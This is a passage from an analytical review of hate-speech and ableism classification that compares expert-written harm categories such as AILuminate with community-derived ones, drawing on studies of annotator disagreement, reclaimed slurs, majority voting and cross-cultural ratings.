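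The hate category illustrates a drawback of this simplicity. It prohibits responses that "demean or dehumanize people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". Under this definition, a chatbot may demean people on any other basis, such as their profession, political affiliation or criminal history. The paper doesn't list the sensitive characteristics, though disability is presumably one of them. According to Lee and Lee in *Towards Safe and Ethical AI*, an earlier version of the benchmark, from 2024, divided hate into demeaning remarks, inflicting physical harm and inflicting emotional harm. The definition in the 2025 paper has no subdivisions.

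Suppose a chatbot tells a blind user, "You cook for yourself? Amazing!" This breaks the rule if it demeans him. The hypothetical coders who came up with "gold star" would say it does, but an annotator who has never received such a compliment would probably see only friendliness. Under the guidance, annotators must set aside their personal views, apply the policy, and assume benign intent when a response is truly ambiguous, so the compliment would probably pass. Although the definition doesn't exclude patronising praise, it wouldn't lead an annotator to look for it.

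The annotators also only have to decide whether a response is unacceptable under any of the hazards, not which one. This is enough for grading a chatbot, but anyone who wanted to reuse the labels to study hate in particular would have to sort the responses again.

People outside the working group have had some influence on the tests. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes how Tattle wrote 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate and another 1,000 on sex-related crimes, drawing on the Uli dataset and working with social workers, journalists, psychologists and researchers. MLCommons wanted these prompts because its main suppliers had relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of Indian culture. The prompts must have made the Hindi test more realistic, but the experts Tattle consulted were helping to write prompts for categories that already existed.

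### How newer classifiers reuse expert lists

Once a list like this is public, other developers adapt it. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) built small classifiers that run on ordinary processors. They reduced AILuminate's twelve hazards to seven categories, partly because some hazards had too few public training examples and partly because they thought a model would detect some hazards in similar ways. They merged hate and defamation, reasoning that both attack an identifiable target.

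Under this scheme, a slur against Roma people and a false story that a named councillor took bribes get the same label. A platform might want to remove the slur at once but ask the councillor for evidence about the story, and it couldn't use the classifier's output to tell the two apart.

Meta's Llama Guard 3 model labelled about 97,000 prompts, and the smaller classifiers learned to reproduce its labels. It had scored highest of the candidates on a separately labelled test, but its macro F1 was only 0.517. The model applied a condensed version of a list that a working group wrote for chatbots, and people targeted by hate had little chance to make corrections at any stage.

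Classifiers can make many errors even when judged by the expert scheme they apply. Lee and Lee describe a check on the 2024 version of AILuminate, which used an earlier version of Llama Guard as its judge. Human annotators reviewed 660 responses that the model had labeled unsafe and agreed that 358 of them (54%) were. They also reviewed 660 responses that it had labeled safe and found 88 of them unsafe.

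*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 moderation systems from 17 developers on eleven harm categories. Three of the categories came from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the rest came from a review of earlier taxonomies. The best systems detected 93% to 96% of the harmful content. But the test included only clear-cut examples, so these scores don't measure how well the systems detect borderline harms such as patronising compliments.

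Researchers now commonly compile lists of risks from other lists. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) counts more than 1,700 risk categories collected from published frameworks. Such a collection helps readers find harms that some lists omit. However, agreement among the lists is weak evidence that they are complete, because the people who wrote them have read one another's work.

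### Why use an expert list at all?

Some harm categories have to follow the law. A developer that must show European regulators that its safeguards cover weapons and cyberattacks needs categories that match the regulators' terms. Waibl and colleagues aligned their categories with the code of practice for this reason. In most countries, companies must report child sexual abuse material to the police, regardless of how a community would classify it. *A Unified Typology of Harmful Content* (Banko, MacKeen and Ray, 2020) recommends defining such material separately from sexual insults, which rarely have legal consequences.

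Shared categories also let researchers compare classifiers. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues couldn't score their models directly against several other safety classifiers because each used a different taxonomy. If every community wrote its own taxonomy and every platform adopted a different one, nobody could tell whether a new classifier was better or had been tested on easier categories.

There are also harms that no community is in a position to describe. Researchers cannot convene the future victims of a nerve gas attack, and they should not ask abused children to code posts. An investigator who has seen a thousand similar messages will recognise a fraud that someone who receives only one may miss.

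Finally, a shared list is cheap to adopt. Lee and Lee cite a warning from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, that the cost of evaluation can determine which companies are able to do it. A small forum could adopt AILuminate's definitions in an afternoon, but it couldn't pay for separate projects with disabled users, Muslim users, trans users and every other group that receives abuse there.

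These are good reasons to keep an expert list but weaker reasons to use only that list. If a platform can afford to add a few categories of its own, only the argument from cost still applies.

Expert lists can also be much more detailed than AILuminate's. Banko and colleagues, who worked for the moderation company Sentropy, separate severe attacks on identity from milder stereotypes and misinformation. Their Identity Attack category includes denying another person's identity, which might cover "But you don't look disabled." It excludes slurs that members of a group use among themselves, so it would not cover the friendly tweets that Chance and Chang collected from Black Twitter. A flattering stereotype would still be hard to classify, because the milder category covers only "pejorative" misrepresentations.

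### Grounded theory with mostly expert participants

Banko and colleagues call their method a grounded theory approach, but they derived their categories mostly from those of other institutions. Their data were the published policies of six platforms, a United Nations treaty, proposals from civil society and advice from health organisations.

Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 52 people over ten months for *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, asking what makes one online harm worse than another. Forty were experts, of whom 31 worked for two companies involved in content moderation and the others included academics, a lawyer and a police officer. The remaining twelve were ordinary social media users.

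Each participant sorted twenty cards from most to least severe while thinking aloud. A card named a kind of content and gave examples, such as "Hate Speech" with slurs and calls for violence against a protected group. The researchers followed Charmaz's constructivist version of grounded theory, coding the interviews as they went and comparing each group of participants with the previous ones. They arrived at four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and eight dimensions of severity:

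| Dimension | How it affected participants' judgements |
|---|---|
| Perspectives | They usually thought the target suffered more than people who merely saw the content |
| Intent | They disagreed about whether good intentions excuse a bad effect |
| Agency | Harm was worse if the person had no choice |
| Experience | People who had lived through a harm tended to rank it higher |
| Scale | Harm was worse with more victims, or with more attackers on one victim |
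| Urgency | Harm was worse if somebody had to act quickly |
| Vulnerability | Harm to children, animals and marginalised groups was worse |
| Sphere | They disagreed about whether public or private abuse is worse |

The study is careful, and its dimensions are useful for deciding what a moderator should look at first. A team that has derived "patronising praise" from disabled people's readings could use the dimension of scale to distinguish one irritating comment from fifty in a day. But the framework is a poor substitute for community-derived categories, because the study's twenty cards came from 66 rules in the published policies of eleven platforms. No card described patronising praise, so nobody in the study could judge how bad it was.

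The twelve ordinary users added no new themes. Scheuerman and colleagues treat this as confirmation, but the users took part last, sorted the same cards, and in half of the interviews answered questions about themes the researchers had already drawn from the experts. Two policy specialists at one of the companies commented on the theory as it developed, and Facebook partly funded the research. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but it means they mainly describe how people in content moderation think.

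Ordinary users ranked posts that promote self-injury or eating disorders as less severe, on average, than the industry experts did. Some participants reasoned that viewers choose whether to act on what they see. Scheuerman and colleagues point out that this is very different from what people with eating disorders had told other researchers, and suggest that some groups may not be able to judge certain harms well. On these posts, the experts' views may have been closer to the affected community's than the general public's were.

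Intent matters most for compliments. Eighteen participants thought that benign intent could matter more than impact, particularly when the outcome was mild. By that reasoning, a well-meant compliment would rank near the bottom in severity. A disabled participant in Phutane and colleagues' study rejected this reasoning when it appeared in a language model's output, saying that "[a]bleism is ableism even if the speaker did not necessarily intend" it.

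Neither the experts nor the ordinary users treated illegality as a reason to call something severe, and even participants with legal expertise did not. A legal category may therefore be necessary for compliance but a bad guide to how much harm a post does.

### Which comments the machines underrated

Phutane and colleagues offer the most direct comparison between affected people and classifiers. In their study, 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled adults in the United States rated the 200 comments, as did the three toxicity classifiers and four language models.

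Comparing average scores alone can mislead, because a rater who gives everything a high number will look sensitive to ableism. A better measure is how far each rater separated the 175 ableist comments from the 25 others. This table gives the difference between the two averages, in points on the ten-point scale:

| Rater | Difference in toxicity | Difference in ableism |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 4.52 | 4.92 |
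| Non-disabled people | 3.57 | 3.94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.97 | 4.61 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.85 | 4.13 |
| Gemini Flash | 3.40 | 3.71 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.31 | 5.12 |
| Azure | 2.05 | no such label |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 1.82 | no such label |
| Perspective | 1.44 | no such label |

The three toxicity classifiers separated the two groups of comments far less well than the language models or people did. On toxicity, the language models did about as well as non-disabled people. Asking about ableism instead widened the gap between the two groups for all four models, but only GPT-4's gap grew much more than people's did. A better category name seems to help some models a lot and others only slightly. The comparison group had just 25 comments, so small differences between models mean little.

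Most of the underrated comments were polite. The classifiers fell further below disabled people on the 113 implicitly ableist comments than on the 62 explicit ones. For explicit comments, the language models' toxicity scores did not differ significantly from disabled people's, but Gemini, Claude and GPT-4 all scored the implicit ones too low. The widest disagreements included these:

| Comment | Disabled people's toxicity rating | Model's toxicity rating |
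|---|---|---|
| "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart." | 9.67 | 3.80 (GPT-4) |
| "Wow your fashion sense is amazing even though you can't see" | 8.40 | 2.60 (Gemini) |

The reported effect sizes need some caution because Phutane and colleagues give a Z statistic of 13.72 for Perspective on the implicit comments, but the paired test they name can't produce a Z above about 9.2 with 113 comments. The averages and examples make the direction of the gap clear, but its exact size on implicit comments is unclear.

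Part of the problem could be that the classifiers' scores are too low. Azure's and OpenAI's tools gave the comments low scores, but their rankings of the comments correlated with disabled people's at 0.56 and 0.57, slightly higher than any language model's. Lowering the threshold would therefore catch some of the ableist comments they miss. But a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation in ranks, so a lower threshold would also flag a good many harmless comments.

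The way the researchers found the comments also favoured the disabled raters. They searched Twitter and Reddit for posts in which disabled people had called something offensive or ableist, and added accounts from published studies. Somebody had already objected to many of the comments, so it's not surprising that other disabled people did too. The study is good evidence that classifiers miss comments that disabled people object to, but it doesn't show how often such comments appear online or how many ordinary compliments a more sensitive classifier would flag.

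The study also does not test two category schemes against each other. The people and the machines used the same two words, and nobody trained a classifier on the disabled participants' ratings.

### What HeartMob's categories caught and missed

*Classification and Its Consequences for Online Harassment* (Blackwell, Dimond and colleagues, 2017) studied a classification scheme that people who had been harassed helped to design. The scheme is used on HeartMob, a website where targets of online harassment can ask volunteers for support. Hollaback!, an organisation that campaigns against harassment in public places, developed the site with journalists, academics and feminist activists who had experienced severe abuse. People who submit a case choose from lists the kind of harassment, such as stalking, and the apparent motive, such as racism. The researchers interviewed 18 users, of whom 11 had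 been harassed and 7 had joined only to help others.

The platforms' own categories missed harassment that several of these people experienced. One writer spent hours reporting tweets, and by her estimate Twitter judged fewer than a tenth of them threatening. She had learned that a message telling her to shut up and sexually insulting her broke no rule because it contained no threat. Another woman described harassment as "death by a thousand cuts" and complained that people look at each message in isolation. A classifier that scores one post at a time has the same limitation, regardless of who wrote its categories.

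Rules based on legal categories could also produce odd results. Blackwell and colleagues recount a ProPublica investigation of Facebook, whose protected groups came largely from Western law. Facebook left up a US congressman's call for the slaughter of "radicalized" Muslims but removed a Black activist's post that called all white people racist.

HeartMob gave many users recognition that their experience counted as harassment, which the platforms had not done. But its categories failed some people too. One man had lost job opportunities and spent thousands of dollars because a former associate had published defamatory claims about him. He struggled to find a checkbox that fitted and began to doubt that his case was harassment. A woman whose former partner had created 14 websites suggesting that she was a prostitute couldn't find others in her situation and played down her own.

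AILuminate covers this harm under its defamation hazard, which includes false statements likely to injure a living person's reputation. Its privacy hazard might cover the contact details that the former partner published. Lawyers have long treated defamation as a distinct harm, whereas HeartMob's designers concentrated on abuse related to gender, race and other identities. In these two cases, an expert list would have done better than one that targets of harassment helped write.

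The study is small, and its participants were volunteers from one site who were based in the United States and western Europe. Blackwell and colleagues acknowledge that most were white and none identified as transgender. The study can show that both kinds of scheme leave people out, but not which leaves out more.

### A taxonomy from half a million posts

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, made a larger comparison, although they studied harm from AI systems rather than harmful language. They used a Gemini model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts published between January 2025 and June 2026, and found 575,000 that described such harms. The model summarised each of these posts, extracted short concepts from the summary and merged similar concepts in batches. It then arranged the 20,000 most common merged concepts into a hierarchy of 12 categories with 47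 subcategories.

Two researchers compared this taxonomy with the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI risk taxonomy, which experts had compiled from published work:

| How far the Reddit taxonomy covered the MIT subdomain | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | 13 | |
| Partly | 8 | It included cyberattacks but did not mention weapons development |
| Not at all | 3 | Concentration of power, and the welfare and rights of AI systems |

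Rowe and colleagues say that their method reliably finds well-documented harms. That is generous, since it found 13 of 24, or 21 if partial matches count. It missed the others because Reddit users mostly write about their own lives and the researchers kept only the most common concepts. They found some posts on the missing topics, but too few to form a category. The procedure will drop rare catastrophes for the same reason.

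The Reddit posts produced categories that the MIT taxonomy lacked. One covers unfair treatment of gig workers by the software that sets their pay, and another covers grief when a company discontinues or changes an AI companion. Expert taxonomies often treat privacy as a single harm, but the posts produced four privacy subcategories, including leaks of personal information and the use of people's data for training without their consent. Rowe and colleagues count the expert categories missing from the Reddit posts, but not how many of their own 47 subcategories are missing from the MIT taxonomy.

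This taxonomy draws on what ordinary people wrote, but those people had no part in building it. A gig worker who disagreed with the label "algorithmic management injustices" had no chance to say so. Reddit's users are also younger, more male, more American and more educated than the general population. The model that merged the concepts may also have absorbed unusual complaints into familiar ones, as GPT-3.5 did with the WinoQueer answers.

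The finished categories were hard even for people to apply. Two researchers checked the model's labels on 60 posts and agreed with each other on about 72% of them before discussion. After resolving their differences, they judged 89% of the labels correct. The method looks promising as a quick way to find candidate categories, which affected people could then accept, split or reject.

### AILuminate's hate category beside a list of ableist speech

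No published scheme in which disabled people did all the coding is available to compare with AILuminate. The closest in this material is the set of types that Phutane and colleagues used to label their comments. They took these from earlier research on the abuse disabled people receive, so the distinctions come partly from disabled people, though researchers named them. The comparison isn't quite fair to AILuminate, which was written for chatbot answers, but developers do reuse its hate category for other text.

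| | AILuminate's hate category | Types of ableist speech |
|---|---|---|
| Slurs | Included if they demean | Included |
| Eugenic remarks | Included if they dehumanise | Included |
| Threats | Left to the crime categories | Included |
| Patronising remarks | Not mentioned | Included |
| Invasive questions | Not mentioned | Included |
| Denying that someone is disabled | Not mentioned | Included |
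| Abuse of other groups | Included for sensitive characteristics | Omitted |
| Educational and fictional uses | Explicitly allowed | No written exception |
| What it merges | All targeted groups, and every way of demeaning them | Patronising remarks and invasive questions, when sorted only as "implicit" |

The community-derived and expert-written categories both cover slurs and eugenics, which outsiders recognise easily. They differ on remarks that contain no hostile words, which the AI models classified least accurately. AILuminate's expert-written categories handle exceptions better, which might have kept Claude and Llama from marking a protest against a slur as ableist.

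A platform could use both by keeping the expert category for comparison with other systems and adding narrower ones from the community. Putting all of these under "hate" would be a mistake, because Banko and colleagues advise against mixing behaviours that call for different responses. A slur might justify removing a comment, whereas a patronising compliment might call for a private note to the sender or a filter that the recipient can switch on. Calling the compliment hate speech would also make the category harder to defend to the people who send such comments, most of whom mean well.

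### The missing trial

None of these studies trains the same classifier twice, once on an expert scheme and once on a community-derived one. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of the difference between disabled people's judgments and classifiers' outputs comes from the categories and how much from old models, poor training data or badly chosen thresholds.

A team could run a simple trial by having annotators label 8,000 replies to disabled users under both AILuminate's hate category and a community's codebook, then training the same model on each set of labels. Disabled and non-disabled annotators would both need to label the replies under both schemes to separate the effect of the categories from that of the annotators, so the team would train four classifiers.

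It is difficult to choose a fair test for the two classifiers. If the correct answers came from the community's codebook, the community's classifier would almost inevitably score higher, and the expert classifier would have the same advantage under the experts' definitions. A fairer test would ask disabled people who had worked on neither scheme whether they would want each new reply hidden, without mentioning any category. Other users should answer too, because their harmless comments might be hidden.

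The team should also make each classifier flag the same number of replies. Suppose each flags 200 from the test set. If disabled people want 90 of the expert classifier's flagged replies hidden and 120 of the community classifier's, the community scheme has found 30 more with the same number of flags. The test set should also include scams and defamatory posts, scored separately, since a community scheme might miss those. A team whose classifier accepts any written policy could run a rough version of this comparison in a few days by swapping one policy for the other.

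It should also record how many hours each scheme took to write. For a large platform, thirty more replies in a test set might justify several months of meetings, but a small forum might reasonably decide that they don't.

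## Disagreement within the affected community

The three invented coders who defined patronising praise are a tiny part of the disabled community. A team should find out whether other disabled people would apply the category the same way before testing whether it works in another country or on another platform. If other disabled people would apply it differently, the category represents only the people who came to the meetings, rather than the community.

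Reclaimed slurs, which outsiders have used to insult a group and some of its members now use with pride or affection, are a good test case for disagreement within a community. Members generally know that such a word can be hostile or friendly, but they may disagree about whether a particular use is hostile.

### Three reclaimed slurs

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied slurs aimed at LGBTQIA+ people (the f-word), women (the b-word) and Black people (the n-word). Six annotators labelled posts containing the f-word, nine the b-word and six the n-word. All 21 belonged to a community that had reclaimed the word, and each read 100 posts. They answered seven questions, and this table gives their agreement on each, measured by Krippendorff's alpha:

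| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the author is an insider, does the word express pride, camaraderie or neither? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Whom is the word aimed at? | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| What is the context (a quotation or sarcasm, for example)? | 0.13 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Is there a second context? (optional) | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
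| Should a moderation model report the post if the author is an insider? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Should it report the post if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

These figures are low, especially since the annotators were all recruited through organisations for AI researchers and probably had more in common with each other than most members of their communities do.

But Chance and colleagues' annotators had no training and were told to answer from their own experience, not as representatives of a group. Röttger and colleagues also found little agreement among people who gave personal opinions, and far more among those who had detailed guidelines. Chance and colleagues had no outsiders label the same posts, so we don't know whether insiders agreed more or less than outsiders would have. Their results are good evidence that a shared identity doesn't produce agreement by itself,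 but the same people might still have agreed on a rule after discussing it.

Some disagreements were mostly about what a post meant, rather than about values. In British slang the f-slur can mean a cigarette, and one post used the b-word for a dog. Another post mentioned wanting "a lemonade moment", which one reader took as a reference to Beyoncé and another found meaningless. A glossary or the surrounding conversation would settle most such cases.

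Other disagreements would remain even with a glossary. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word, because they thought of it as belonging to gay men who aren't trans. Anyone writing a codebook that excuses "use by insiders" would have to decide whether this person is an insider. People interviewed about the b-word said older speakers mostly use it as an insult, while younger ones are more likely to use it in a friendly way.

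The author's identity made a large difference to what annotators wanted reported:

| Slur | Share of answers in favour of reporting, insider author | Share in favour, outsider author |
|---|---|---|
| F-word | 29% | 56% |
| B-word | 41% | 56% |
| N-word | 24% | 54% |

A classifier given only the text can't apply this distinction. Chance and colleagues oppose using software to guess who the author is, because that would help build surveillance systems.

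They also measured the gap between each post's identity-attack score from Perspective and the share of annotators who would report the post. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.14 when annotators imagined an outsider as the author and 0.42 when they imagined a Black author, so Perspective in effect scored the posts as if outsiders had written them all. The b-word gaps were closer together, at 0.22 for outsiders and 0.18 for insiders. For the f-word, the gaps were about 0.3 either way, so the scores matched neither assumption well.

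A single rule about reclaimed slurs might therefore fail even if each community agreed about its own word. When a post discussed the slur itself, the author's identity mattered more to annotators for the n-word and less for the f-word, although the samples are too small for a firm conclusion.

### Queer slang

Agreement looks much better in *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 3,405 sentences from subtitles, podcasts and Reddit, with more than 500 slang terms used by queer people. The first author labelled most of the sentences, and 33 volunteers from outside the team then labelled 20 each. The agreement is between a researcher's labels and those of people recruited to check them for the community.

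Veloso and colleagues measured agreement using Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance. Agreement was 0.79 on whether the slang definition fitted the sentence, 0.66 on whether the sentence was harmful, and 0.22 on whether the author was an insider.

These numbers aren't comparable with the alphas above, because AC1 gives much higher scores than alpha when nearly all the labels are the same. If two annotators each call five of the same hundred sentences harmful but never pick the same one, their kappa is about −0.05 and their AC1 is 0.89. Nearly all the sentences in SLAyiNG are harmless, since the researchers had already removed those they judged harmful. Cohen's kappa was zero for the first two questions. The volunteers never saw the removed sentences, so they could object only to ones the researchers had kept.

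The volunteers' answers on the difficult sentences are more informative. The researchers had set aside 121 sentences, apparently written by insiders, because they couldn't decide whether the sentences were harmful. Volunteers read 86 of these and called most of them harmless. Removing every sentence the researchers were unsure about would have deleted a good deal of speech that these readers had no problem with.

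The low agreement on authorship makes an insider exception even harder to apply. Chance and colleagues' annotators were told to imagine both an insider and an outsider as the author, but the SLAyiNG volunteers had to infer who was speaking from the sentence, and they often disagreed with the researcher.

Veloso and colleagues also ran the harmless sentences through two toxicity classifiers, which flagged 8% and 31% of them. Reclaimed slurs got the highest scores, along with some drag slang such as "throw shade", which means to insult someone subtly. Much of this slang began among Black and Latino drag performers and trans people. A platform that checked only its average error rate for queer users could miss that some of them lose far more posts than others. The study also lacks older people's views, since none of the volunteers whose labels counted was older than 42.

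### A conversation before labelling

Teams usually look for insiders by asking a screening question, such as whether a person has migrated or belongs to a minority religion. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, tested whether screening annotators this way changes the labels. They recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada, half of whom had passed a screener for relevant experience. Each person rated ten of 30 short posts about immigration, religion or gender on a five-point scale from "not harmful" to "clearly harmful".

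The people who passed the screener found the posts more relevant to their own lives, but their harm ratings did not differ detectably from everyone else's (p = .61). This evidence is limited because the screener for posts about religion accepted Buddhists, Hindus, Muslims and others, so people could pass it without belonging to the religion that a post was about. The disabled raters in Phutane and colleagues' study did belong to the group that the comments targeted, and they gave higher ratings than non-disabled people.

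Broad racial categories can also count people as insiders when a comment is about a group they don't belong to. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (Ostrowicki and Plisiecki, 2026) compared white annotators with all annotators of colour on comments about people of colour. The two groups responded to slightly different cues, and this difference explained about 1.9% of the variation that the rest of the model left unexplained. But the comparison counts a Latino annotator as an insider for a comment about Black people.

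Munir and colleagues also had 60 participants complete a guided conversation before labelling the posts. Each participant read about a public dispute, such as a town hall meeting on housing for migrants, and then answered up to five questions from a language model about their connection to the subject. The model turned the answers into a short first-person account, which the participant could refer to while labelling. The other 44 participants labelled the posts without the conversation or the account.

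| | Without the conversation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm rating | 2.78 | 3.12 |
| Agreement (alpha) | .111 | .066 |
| Explanations that cite the annotator's own position or knowledge | 21% | 51% |

(The last row comes from a smaller sample of 240 written explanations.)

The conversation raised the harm ratings and made people agree less. On posts about gender, the mean rating hardly moved, from 2.94 to 2.88, but the ratings spread out because some people became more concerned and others less. A team that compared only the averages would have missed this effect. Some annotators attributed their lower ratings to their own background, saying they had never come across the hostile meaning.

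These findings need caution because the researchers generated the posts and kept only those that people with different backgrounds would plausibly read differently. That selection almost guaranteed low agreement, and the effects are probably larger than they would be on ordinary posts. The researchers report lower agreement separately for religion and gender but not for immigration, which more than half of the participants labelled.

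Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, which is called a demand effect. Munir and colleagues reply that this would have pushed people towards the same answer, but the answers varied. I don't think that reply fully works, even setting aside who is making it, because someone who has just spent ten minutes discussing their own life may feel expected to draw on it when labelling, and different lives would lead to different labels.

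If the effect is real, the conversation belongs in open coding, where it could bring out readings the team hasn't thought of. Once the codebook is finished, encouraging annotators to think about their own history would make the labels less consistent.

### Is there a right answer?

Researchers disagree about what to do with results like these. Munir and colleagues are perspectivists, who hold that people in different social positions can read a post differently without any of them being wrong. On this view, a classifier should learn the distribution of readings. For patronising praise, it might predict that 60% of disabled readers would object to a comment, whereas a yes-or-no category would discard the views of the other 40%. The platform would then decide whether 60% is enough to act on.

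*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) addresses disagreement at the level of the individual, with a system that learns each user's sensitivities from the posts they flag and filters new posts to match. It was up to 32% more accurate than versions without personal profiles. But it starts every new user at the population's median and relies fully on their profile only after they have rated 100 posts, so people with unusual views would have to read a lot of abuse before the filter suited them. Filtering a post for one user also leaves it up for everyone else.

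Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, object that perspectivism gives equal standing to every view about what is racist or sexist, including a racist's. They distinguish hate from offence, which is a personal reaction whose strength only the reader knows. Hate depends on whether a statement draws on one of a culture's stereotypes, which people can identify by studying that culture. "Women need to be protected" is sexist on this account even if a particular woman is pleased to hear it.

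Patronising praise fits this argument well. "You did your own shopping? Amazing!" relies on the idea that disabled people can't do ordinary things, whether or not the recipient minds. On this view, a single community category is a reasonable aim, and an annotator who disagrees may lack the experience to recognise the stereotype or may be judging whether the comment is offensive. Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend labelling stereotyping and offensiveness separately, recruiting annotators with relevant experience, and letting them indicate when they don't have it.

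Somebody has to determine what the cultural norm is, and members of the targeted group don't always agree. Cercas Curry and colleagues accept that belonging to the group may not be enough and that the borders of these concepts are fuzzy. Perspectivists can exclude the racist's view by including only community members in the distribution, but then they too have to decide who is a member.

If Cercas Curry and colleagues are right, people should agree more on whether a use of a slur is derogatory, which is closer to a question about the text, than on whether to report it, which is closer to a personal preference. Chance and colleagues' data allow a rough test of this. Agreement was higher on derogatory use for all three slurs, but the highest alpha was only 0.33. Separating hate from offence probably removes some of the disagreement but leaves most of it.

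*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) offers a similar hint. It studies HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. In 43% of the disputed test posts, the annotators were split only between hate speech and offensive. If disputes were spread evenly across the three possible pairs of labels, the figure would be about a third. When two annotators split this way, they had usually highlighted much the same words as their reason. They saw the same evidence but drew the line between the two labels in different places. The scheme also made them choose one label, although a post can be both hateful and offensive.

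For a community's codebook, I would ask both whether a comment treats an everyday activity as a feat and whether the reader wants it hidden. Members can discuss the first question and write rules for it, and a platform needs such rules if it is going to remove or label posts for everyone. The second question is up to each reader, and a filter on that person's own screen can use the answer even if others disagree.

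### What a majority vote removes

Most projects settle disagreements by majority vote. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024), which examined two datasets on sexism, reports that majority labels captured people's opinions well in clear cases. Majority vote works less well when a comment hurts only some members of a community.

Take the invented comment "Must be nice to be at home all day." A disabled person with a well-paid remote job might hear small talk. Someone who lives on disability benefits might hear an accusation of scrounging. Suppose that a fifth of the community hears the accusation and nobody else does. If a team picks three members at random, the probability that at least two of them call the comment harmful is

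3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 0.10

With nine annotators, the probability that at least five do so falls to about 2%. Recruiting more people usually improves data, but here it makes the poorer members more likely to be outvoted. The same is true for older members. People who belong to two minorities, such as Black trans people within the queer community, are even more likely to be outvoted because they are a smaller share of the pool.

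Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for such losses in a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by the same 123 people. They fitted a simple set of rules to each demographic group's ratings and compared it with rules fitted to the overall majority vote. Most groups had rules that picked out conversations they considered unsafe but the majority considered safe. The majority's rules were closest to those of women, white people, Generation Z and people with degrees, the largest groups in their demographic categories. The raters were not members of one targeted community, and education is only a rough stand-in for income. I know of no study that measures how often older or poorer members of a targeted group are outvoted by its other members.

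Training on the disputed labels doesn't recover the views lost in a majority vote. Muhumuza and colleagues' standard model matched the majority label on 80% of the posts where annotators had been unanimous and 58% of those where they had disagreed. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since a two-to-one vote could easily have gone the other way. They also tried a model that learned each annotator's judgements separately, an approach that *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) had proposed for preserving minority views. It did slightly worse on the disputed posts, at 55%, though it was less confident when it was wrong. But it averaged its predictions for all the annotators at the end, which is close to taking another majority vote.

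Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the smaller groups' rules to the majority's, so that the system flags anything that any group considers harmful. This would catch the remark about staying at home, but it could work very badly for reclaimed slurs. The added rules can only create more flags, so members who use a reclaimed slur would lose their posts whenever another part of the community objected to the word.

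Perspective already behaves a little like a system that reports a post if one annotator objects. Chance and colleagues compared its scores on n-word posts, assuming a Black author, with two ways of counting annotators' votes. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the distance was 0.27 when one objection was enough to report a post and 0.74 when it took a majority. A majority vote would have protected more of this speech. Whether majority voting hurts a minority depends on whether its members want such posts removed or want to be able to write them.

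A team needs to know who disagreed as well as how many people did, but this doesn't always require a long demographic form. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reports that questions about people's experiences online helped predict their ratings while limiting how much demographic information researchers had to collect. Annotators also have to feel free to disagree. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes workers who give the answer they think the client wants because they can't afford to lose the pay.

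With that information, the team can examine the disputed comments before counting votes. If everyone who objected to "Must be nice to be at home all day" lives on benefits, they have probably identified a separate harm category, being accused of living off others, which the three original coders missed because it had never happened to them.

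## Do the categories transfer to other populations?

Disabled people in the same society disagree about whether "Must be nice to be at home all day" is an accusation or small talk. In another country, the insults, their targets and the rules of politeness may all be different. Suppose a platform uses the invented coders' category of patronising praise in India. Disabled people there may receive a kind of abuse that the scheme doesn't name (an absent category). They may recognise patronising praise but disagree with the coders about which comments belong in it (a shifted boundary). Or they may sort the comments the same way but disagree about how bad they are (a difference in severity). An absent category calls for a new entry in the codebook and a shifted boundary for a different definition, while a difference in severity may only call for a different penalty.

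### Disabled people in the United States and India

Phutane and Vashistha (2025) came close to running this test in *Disability Across Cultures*. They randomly selected 100 comments, 85 ableist and 15 not, from the set that disabled people had rated in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*. Then 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India rated comments from 0 to 10 for toxicity and for ableism, and explained some of their ratings.

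Going by the averages, the category travels well. The ableist comments had a mean ableism rating of 6.47 from the Americans and 6.97 from the Indians. The Indian raters also gave the harmless comments higher ratings, at 2.43 compared with 1.12. But the ratings of individual comments look quite different:

| Comment | Ableism rating, United States | Ableism rating, India |
|---|---|---|
| "All people with disabilities are defective" | 9.11 | 9.56 |
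| "Don't be sad ur a superhero!!" | 6.89 | 2.40 |
| "I attended a charity for your disability once, it was very motivating" | 5.78 | 2.80 |
| "It's amazing how positive you are!" | 5.28 | 1.63 |
| "Are you sure your partner loves you?" | 0.67 | 8.13 |

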